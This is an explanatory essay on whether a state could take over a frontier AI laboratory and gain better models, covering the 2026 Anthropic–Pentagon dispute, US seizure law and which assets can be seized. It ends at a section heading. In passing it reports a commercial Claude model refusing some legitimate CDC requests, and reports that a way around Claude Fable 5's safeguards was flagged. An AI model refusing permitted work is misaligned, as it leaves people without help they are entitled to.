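# Could a state take over an AI laboratory and gain capability from it?

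## What a takeover is and what would count as a gain

A state takes over an AI laboratory when it gains the power to direct the laboratory's research against the will of the people who ran it, whether by ownership, by legal order or by force. For years the possibility mostly interested AI safety researchers, scenario writers and officials working in private. It reached ordinary politics in early 2026, when the US Department of War and Anthropic fell out over military use of Anthropic's Claude models, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. By the summer a senator had introduced a bill to bring half of each of the largest AI companies into public ownership, and officials were discussing smaller stakes with the companies.

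Most of those proposals have little to do with getting better AI. But a state might want a laboratory because it expects to gain more capable models than it could otherwise have.

### What a laboratory consists of

A frontier laboratory is an organisation that can train models at or near the best current level of capability. A model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the code to run them. The weights are the laboratory's most valuable possession, and anyone who has them, the code and enough chips can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and it does not improve unless somebody trains it further. To make the next model, a laboratory also needs training data, code to manage the training run, a great deal of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and staff who know how to put these together. Customers and investors fund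 the work, and a company or other legal entity owns the assets and signs the contracts.

Anthropic gave figures for several of these parts in the prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year on its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion in the same period, or 55 per cent of revenue, down from 201 per cent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion in hand.

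Anthropic rents much of its computing power. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over the next seven to ten years, and Anthropic must pay for many parts of its agreements whether or not it uses the capacity. A state that seized the company would therefore acquire contracts and their bills, but in many cases would not acquire the machines.

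Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The law requires such a company to weigh a public purpose against its investors' profits.

### Where a takeover begins

Anthropic refused a term in a government contract that would have allowed Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. By mid-June, the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. A customer that leaves, even a large one, does not direct the laboratory's research. Procurement would become takeover if the state could force the laboratory to do the work anyway. The law most often mentioned here is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the US president give government orders priority and allocate materials,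 services and facilities for national defence.

Regulation also falls short of takeover. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a regulator could keep a product off the market but could not tell the researchers what to build next.

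Since 2024, writers on AI policy have used the term "soft nationalisation" for the wide range of arrangements between regulation and takeover, in which state control grows through contracts, reporting duties, security rules and shareholdings without a transfer of ownership. The idea rests on the difference between owning a laboratory and controlling it. A government worried about cyberattacks or weapons wants a say over a few uses of the technology, and it can get that more cheaply than by expropriating some of the most valuable companies in the world. The Cairo Review describes how control might build up in the United States, starting with reporting and model evaluations, then extending to a say over some releases and over who may use a model, and then to classified development work and a government claim on computing capacity. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures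 prove inadequate, or after a crisis.

The United States has taken some steps towards soft nationalisation. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing for frontier models but created a voluntary channel through which laboratories can give the government 30 days' access before release. A government would probably go further the more alarmed it was, because legal and financial obstacles that seem prohibitive in normal times may not stop it in an emergency. Soft nationalisation becomes a takeover once officials can set the research agenda over the laboratory's objections, even if no shares have changed hands.

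A state can also own shares in a laboratory without taking it over. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested giving US sovereign funds a 5 per cent stake in each leading AI company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argued that any such stake should stay passive, held by a separate fund with capped or suspended voting rights and no power over what the models produce. On those terms, the state would collect dividends without changing how the laboratory operates.

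The size of a state's shareholding does not by itself determine how much control it has. Under Anthropic's listing plan, a single share carries 50.1 per cent of the voting power on key corporate matters, and the company's seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote it. A state that owned half of the ordinary stock could still lose every one of those votes unless a statute also changed the voting rules. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes the US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it real influence by letting it veto some corporate decisions, but a veto can only block a decision.

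Suppose another country's soldiers occupy a laboratory's campus. This is a takeover if the researchers stay and follow the occupier's orders, regardless of who legally owns the company. If the researchers have left, the occupier controls only buildings. The computers may also be elsewhere, in a data centre on another continent run by a cloud company that can close the laboratory's account.

A foreign taker is a state that gains control of a laboratory outside its jurisdiction by occupation, annexation or pressure. A home government, whose law the laboratory operates under, starts from a much stronger position because its courts and orders can reach the staff, the bank accounts and any suppliers in the same country at once. A foreign taker has power only where its troops are present or its threats are effective.

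Theft is the easiest case to rule out as a takeover, because a thief who copies a checkpoint gains no control over the lab's staff, who go on training the successor. Anthropic trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, partly to make the weights harder to steal. The thief does gain a copy of the model, but that is different from what a state would hope to gain by a takeover.

### Access and progress

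Stealing a model gives the thief an access gain, because it can use a model that it could not use before. A state makes a progress gain if a takeover gets it better later models than its baseline, meaning what it would otherwise have bought, built or copied. The state may therefore make no progress gain even if the laboratory keeps producing models.

A state can easily have the first without the second. If a state had seized Anthropic in June 2026 and got Claude Fable 5, the public version of the Mythos 5 model, running on its own chips, its access gain would have been large, assuming it had no access to the model before. But it might then have lost so many researchers that the laboratory trained nothing more. By 19 November, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had two new models. Anthropic, which in reality had not been seized, had released Fable 5.2,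 and Mowshowitz put Astra level with Fable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. The imagined state would still have been running Fable 5, and if it could buy from OpenAI, it would have done better to seize nothing.

The US National Security Agency was reportedly already using Anthropic's most capable model in June 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, so a takeover by the home government would add little access. Only a progress gain could justify it on grounds of capability. A foreign state shut out of the best models has a lower baseline, so a few months' use of one might help its intelligence service a good deal, even if the laboratory never produced another.

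### Other reasons for public ownership

Most people who argued for public ownership in 2026 were after something else, and they would judge a takeover by other measures.

Sharing the profits is the most popular aim. On 18 June Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the tax would create a fund worth about $7 trillion at current valuations, and its 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. The tax would fall on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), and a seven-member commission would vote the shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders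 calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders gave two reasons for the plan, a public say in how the technology develops and a public share of the wealth. Capability was not one of them. When he introduced the bill, he said that Americans must be able "to slow it down", so a result he would count as a success could be a failure for a state that wants better models. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) applauds both of his goals but takes a very different view of how to reach them.

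The Trump administration's interest has also been mainly financial. A Reuters column describes preliminary talks in which officials and companies, including OpenAI, discussed the firms voluntarily giving up shares, with the returns going to public purposes or to households. The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel was an encouraging precedent. It took about 10 per cent of the company in August 2025, and by June 2026 the stake's value had grown from some $10 billion to about $50 billion.

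Others want public ownership for safety reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. A state that takes over a laboratory for this reason may be content if the laboratory's research slows or stops.

A takeover could also be a rescue. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed that the government nationalize the two companies if investors abandon them. (This Sanders is Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator.) Public bodies like the national laboratories would take over the research, and something like a public utility would run the data centres. Pay would fall to civil-service levels, and staff who disliked that could leave. The public laboratories would also train fewer large models and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence.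 The plan is meant to make AI more useful and accountable, and it accepts losses of staff and training that a state seeking progress would try hard to avoid. Its condition has also not been met, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects all such proposals, both "hard" and "soft". He argues that political decisions would replace the competition among firms that shows which ideas work, and that innovation would suffer.

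### The argument in six premises

The case that a state could take over a laboratory and gain capability from it needs six things to be true:

1. **Authority.** The taker has the legal power, or the force, to give orders that the laboratory must follow.
2. **Assets.** The weights, code, data and compute come under its control in working condition.
3. **Knowledge.** It obtains what the staff know. This includes tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people use but have not written down and that passes mainly by working together.
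4. **Effort.** Enough of the staff stay, and work hard and honestly enough, to keep the research moving.
5. **Supply.** Money, chips and electricity keep coming.
6. **Advantage.** The resulting models beat the baseline.

A progress gain needs all six. Even willing researchers can't train a model without chips, and the best-equipped data centre is of little use if the people who know how to run a large training job have left. An access gain needs only the weights, the code, enough chips to run the model and a few competent engineers, so a thief with a checkpoint can achieve it without any authority.

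The argument needs all six premises to be true, so it can be weaker than any one of them looks. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). These numbers are only an illustration, and the premises are surely not independent. For instance, researchers who refuse to work will also refuse to explain things, so the premises about effort and knowledge tend to be true or false together. Such links raise the joint chance above 26 per cent, but they cannot raise it above 80 per cent, the chance of any single premise.

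If China seized an AI laboratory, it could have the authority, assets and supply it needed and still end up with worse models than if it had left the laboratory alone. Beijing has more ways than Washington to make a private company cooperate, and it can supply state compute. The Cairo Review nonetheless expects Beijing to steer its laboratories rather than seize them, because a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers or slowed its work could fall behind even with privileged access to that compute.

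## Legal and corporate control of a laboratory, and the Anthropic dispute

The US government's powers to direct a private company are weaker than the Chinese government's, but they are not trivial. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, threatened to use one of them against Anthropic but did not carry out the threat. No US government has tried to take over an AI laboratory, so no court has ruled on whether it could. The evidence comes from statutes Congress wrote with factories in mind, a few Supreme Court cases about steel, coal and laundry, and what officials did in 2026 when Anthropic refused them.

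### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. Its best-known power is the priority order, which lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before other customers' orders, if it is capable of the work. The Pentagon gives this priority to roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly for routine supplies, and each contractor passes the priority down to its own suppliers. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is too small to deter a frontier laboratory, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance, and defying a court is far more dangerous.

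The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to stop companies exporting masks and gloves that American hospitals needed. A president might use it to move data-centre capacity from commercial customers to a government project, or from one laboratory to another. But he can control how a material is sold in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption.

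Other parts of the Act are less coercive. Competitors that cooperate on national defence under a government-approved voluntary agreement get a legal defence against antitrust suits, so several laboratories could pool their safety research or even train a model together. The government can also demand information. President Biden used that power in an October 2023 order that made companies report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it every few years.

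It is unclear whether the Act can compel a company to make something that does not exist yet. If the government wants more of a model that a laboratory already sells, a priority order plainly covers it. But the government might want the same model without the contract terms that limit its use, or a new model retrained to do what the current one refuses to do. Commerce Department rules let a supplier turn down a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A laboratory could use the rule on terms of sale to defend its usage policy, and the rule on items it does not supply to refuse retraining.

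The government could reply to both arguments. Frontier laboratories regularly train new models, and Anthropic has already built special versions for national security customers, so officials could call another version a variation on a product it already sells. They could also cite General Motors, which had never made a ventilator when Trump invoked the Act in March 2020 to make it produce them. But GM was already preparing to build ventilators with Ventec, so the government did not have to overcome a refusal.

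Hegseth's threat to Anthropic mostly concerned contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Removing them would not have changed the model. An order to retrain Claude would be harder to enforce. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model as a company updates ordinary software, so it would have to train a new model to replace it. Its researchers would have to choose the data, design the training and decide when the result was good enough. A court can tell whether a factory has delivered 10,000 valves much more easily than whether a laboratory has tried its best. Anthropic might also argue that the values it trains into a model are a form of speech, which the government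 may not dictate.

### Seizure, compensation and the right to quit

A priority order leaves a company's owners in charge. To take control, the government would have to seize the company, and the president lost the leading case on seizure. In April 1952, with a strike about to shut the steel industry during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to stay on as operating managers for the government. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman had no power to do this. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that such a power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither provided it.

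Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress opposes it. Truman was acting against Congress's will, since in 1947 it had considered and rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants to settle strikes.

A president who seized an AI laboratory by decree would face a similar objection. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953. But the Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. A general-purpose model that civilians use fits that wording badly, though a special military version might fit it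 better. Congress could also pass a new statute quickly in an emergency. *Youngstown* is therefore a serious obstacle to a president acting alone, but much less of one if Congress supports him.

Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, which courts usually measure by the property's market value. During the Second World War the army took over a laundry in Omaha for its own use, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as for the building and machines. In 1951 the court made the government bear some of the operating losses of a coal mine it had seized in 1943 to head off a strike.

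By that standard, a laboratory would be expensive to take. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November by selling only some of its shares. A government that took the company would owe the value of the whole business on the day of the taking, including what investors expected to earn from models not yet trained. Because the value is set on that day, the government would owe the same amount even if the researchers resigned the following week.

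The laboratory's employees could also resign. The Defense Production Act lets the government compel contracts, but it expressly excludes employment contracts. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime for an indebted labourer to quit. American courts do not order people to perform personal services, even under a contract they have signed. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Conscription is the main exception. The Supreme Court upheld the draft in 1918, but the government's power to induct anyone lapsed in 1973. Congress would have to pass a statute to restore it, and could perhaps write one that covered engineers.

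### Who controls a laboratory from within

A state could avoid a fight with a laboratory's managers by controlling the people who appoint them. At most frontier laboratories these people are not the ordinary shareholders, so identifying them takes some care.

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. When the company took this form in October 2025, the foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent, but only the foundation could appoint directors. A state that bought all the shares not held by the foundation would still be unable to choose the board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments on safety and governance before allowing the restructuring, so two US state governments already have some influence over how OpenAI is run.

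Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their special class of shares lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. Even if a government won over the trustees, the seven co-founders could still overrule it on key corporate matters, where the single share they jointly hold outvotes all the others.

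Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of the votes at Alphabet through the same kind of shares. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's laboratory, is not a separate listed company, so a state would have to control Alphabet or separate the laboratory from it, along with the chips and data centres the laboratory shares with the rest of Google.

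The federal government has no general power to appoint directors to a solvent private company. In September 2008, a federal regulator put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship and assumed the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers. But the companies were close to failure, and the regulator acted under a statute that Congress had passed five weeks earlier. Congress has given no regulator similar powers over AI laboratories.

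If a state got its own directors onto a laboratory's board, they could replace the chief executive, remove the usage limits, withdraw any lawsuits and have the weights copied onto government machines. The legal questions about the Defense Production Act would no longer matter, because the company would consent to whatever the government asked. But the new board would have no more power over the staff than the old one had. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

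### The two limits and the ultimatum

Anthropic and the Pentagon worked together closely before their dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company had also received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

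In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in every AI contract it signed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei defended the exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the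 military makes operational decisions and said that his exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

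Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that some senators called this an "incoherent and extreme position" because the government was treating the same company as both dangerous and indispensable. The two threats do conflict as statements about Claude, but they were compatible enough as bargaining tactics, since either would have punished a refusal.

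### The orders of 27 February and the two designations

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He wrote that he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply if it did not help during those months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The law firm Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) says that choosing a designation was apparently a step back from the Defense Production Act.

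Anthropic received the formal notices, issued under two statutes, on 4 March. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or the command of troops. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." such a system (Mayer Brown, 2026). Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company, according to Quartz (2026).

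Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models were acutely vulnerable to manipulation, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In his view, the department would be relying on a black box that a hostile party controlled. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, used the talks for publicity, and questioned the use of its technology in an operation that its contract allowed.

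The Pentagon's lawyer later said the department had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

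Several of Michael's claims did not hold up well. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. The "approval role" came from Anthropic's suggestion, at a December meeting, that the department could phone to request an exception to one of the limits. By late March the government had stopped warning of a shutdown in mid-operation and was warning instead that Anthropic might secretly add something to a future model. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

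The worry about dependence is still justified after these corrections. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. A buyer can test what the current model refuses, but the developer decides what the next one will be trained to refuse, which gives a state a reason to want more control over a laboratory than a customer has.

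### From the March injunction to the June export controls

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes have different routes of appeal. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, blocked the presidential order, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

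On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to MeriTalk, this meant Anthropic could not contract with the Pentagon but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

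While the government fought Anthropic in court, other officials were trying to get access to the company's newest model, and were gaining it by agreement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and briefed several agencies on it. Ten days later, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House staff.

The Commerce Department intervened next. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and Fable 5 to the public. Three days later, the department required it to deny both models to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Blocking only foreign nationals is hard because a company rarely knows the nationality of everyone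 who uses its software.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models. Some analysts thought the aim had been to keep Mythos from the Chinese government, while others complained that outsiders could not see how officials had reached or reversed the decision. The episode also prompted other countries to renew their efforts to depend less on American technology. A single department had kept a laboratory's best products off the market for 18 days. American customers lost access to two models during that time, and the department did not gain a better model as a result.

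### The rulings of August and September

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by not giving the company a hearing first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, and that nothing in the statute allowed Hegseth to order defence contractors to boycott the company. The department had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. It had instead used one from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

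Anthropic lost one claim about presidential power that bears directly on a takeover. Citing *Youngstown*, Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to order every agency to drop its products. The district court rejected this because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his powers. The ruling is probably of little help in judging a seizure, because Trump's order concerned what the government itself uses, while the order in *Youngstown* was to seize private steel mills.

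On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after it refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. He and Judge Neomi Rao had pressed the same concern at the May hearing, where Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

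Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, by the same panel or the full court. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic disputed the majority's reading of "otherwise manipulate" in the statute. The majority took the phrase to cover arranging, operating or controlling a system, whatever the supplier's motive. Anthropic argued that, on this reading, a law against hostile foreign actors "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

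### Exclusion and compulsion

If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can threaten any laboratory that limits military use of its models. How much the threat matters depends on the laboratory's other customers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But the Congressional Research Service doubted that the effect would be large, noting that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. That comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's resilience, since Judge Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures for most of that time.

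None of the rulings decides whether the government could have forced Anthropic to work. Judge Lin objected to punishment for speech and to the lack of a hearing, and neither objection would necessarily apply to an order that officials issued quietly and with proper notice. Her March injunction still allowed the government to take any lawful action available to it on 27 February, which would include a valid order under the Defense Production Act. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon about which products to keep out of its systems, but a judge could accept that and still doubt that the Pentagon may tell a company what to build.

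Even the six months of continued service that Trump and Hegseth demanded did not test whether the government could compel an unwilling laboratory, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth also had little need to press the matter, since by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed terms for classified work with xAI, Google and six other companies. A president would have a stronger motive to compel a laboratory if it were far ahead of its rivals, or if they all refused the same request. If Hegseth had used the Act and won, he would have obtained an existing model on looser terms, which is an access gain. The dispute offers no direct evidence about whether a state can force a laboratory to produce a better model.

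The government has taken little formal control since then. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord, which AP described as voluntary, on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. The appointment cannot by itself give Clayton legal power over a private company, so he would still need a statute that allowed him to direct a laboratory's research without its consent.

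## What can be seized and how fast it loses value

A government with the legal power to run a laboratory, or an army with the force to do so, cannot use it without working weights, code, data and machines. Few of these are in the laboratory's offices, and other companies own many of them.

### Weights, code, records and data

A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Laboratories normally keep saved copies encrypted in cloud storage and load working copies onto the servers that run the model for customers. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sell access to Claude, so working copies are on machines owned by several companies, and some of those machines are outside the United States. A home government could order the laboratory's managers to hand over the weights and the decryption keys, and could turn to the cloud companies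 if the managers refused. A foreign state would need a person with the right credentials, which colleagues elsewhere could cancel within minutes.

Running the model takes more hardware than storing it on a drive, but not much more. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so it could hold the trillion-parameter model and serve a small group of users. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, and the largest may need several such servers. Even so, a state could probably run Claude for a few hundred analysts on hardware it already had.

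The code is also a set of files, but engineers write much of it for particular chips. Serving code splits a model across many chips and distributes requests among them. Training code synchronizes tens of thousands of chips for weeks and restarts the run when some of them fail. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and a state that seized the code but had different chips would have to rewrite the lower layers. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is doing similar work as it moves its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, has half the memory of Nvidia's newest and, on paper, runs models at about a twenty-fifth of the speed. If China obtained Claude's weights, it could run them on its own chips, but slowly and at a high cost per answer.

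Experiment records hold the results of thousands of small training runs, including the failures, so a successor need not repeat them. They leave out whatever staff did not write down. Laboratories keep these records in logging tools and shared documents, many of them hosted by outside software firms. A home government could order those firms to hand the records over, while an occupying army might find fragments on laptops. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory who writes as jhallard doubts that such material is much use elsewhere. Any competitor can use more chips, but an improvement designed for one model architecture may not work in another. This is a serious problem for a state that wants to give one laboratory's methods to a friendlier rival, and a smaller one for a state that keeps the laboratory whole.

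The training data are partly replaceable. Anyone with enough storage can collect text from the public web, but not the licensed archives or the practice tasks that laboratories buy from specialist contractors. A home government could seize the files and, with a suitable statute, override the licences. A foreign government could use what it copied but could not force the contractors to supply more. Customer data are harder to keep current. According to jhallard, people flock to the best models, and their corrections and unusual requests help train the next ones. A seized archive of these exchanges would stop growing once the customers left.

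### Machines that belong to someone else

Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco, but one of the largest clusters it trains on is Amazon's Project Rainier, in Indiana. Researchers in San Francisco log in to it remotely. Amazon decides which accounts may connect, replaces failed chips and arranges the electricity.

If an armed force occupied Anthropic's San Francisco office during a training run in Indiana, an administrator in another city could cancel the credentials of everyone in the building. If nobody at Anthropic did so, Amazon could suspend the company's account. The run would stop, leaving its latest checkpoint in Amazon's storage, and the occupiers would have some laptops that would soon lock. To get further, they would need Amazon's help or control of the Indiana site.

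The US government could send orders to the lab's cloud company instead of taking over the office, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid warrant must hand over a customer's data even if they are on a server in another country. The law is for criminal investigations and would not authorise a takeover, but it is an example of American law reaching a foreign server through the company that runs it. The host country could still object, cut the power or take the building.

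Other home governments are in a weaker position. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could occupy its offices and give lawful orders to many of its researchers. But Alphabet, in California, would still control the weights and chips.

A foreign state might gain more by seizing a data centre on its own territory than by seizing an office abroad. If a cloud company served Claude from there, local police could remove the servers. But the decryption keys might be elsewhere, and a model held in a server's working memory is lost when the power goes off. The company could also delete its copies remotely if it had any warning.

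The Cairo Review recounts reports that Amazon Web Services, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 shortly before the Commerce Department imposed its June export controls. By that account, Amazon helped to prompt the government's action against Anthropic. The Cairo Review suggests that laboratories, governments and cloud providers may come to share control over releases. A cloud provider could therefore be willing to help its home government take over a laboratory, but it would probably oppose a foreign state that tried to do so and could cut off the computing that state needed.

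A state that took over Google's or Meta's laboratory would also get machines, since both companies own many of the data centres they use. It could also give existing data-centre space to a laboratory it preferred. jhallard thinks this could take only weeks if the new occupant knew how to run the site, whereas new chips take months or years to arrive.

Contracts are the hardest asset to transfer, because each one depends on the other party continuing to perform it. Commercial agreements often let the other party leave if a company changes hands, and foreign customers might leave anyway rather than send their data to a laboratory under state control. Only the home government could suspend these exit rights by statute, and only for companies under its jurisdiction. If a foreign state took the laboratory, the laboratory's own government would almost certainly use sanctions to forbid American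 suppliers from dealing with it. The laboratory would then lose its computing capacity even if every researcher stayed.

### The TSMC argument

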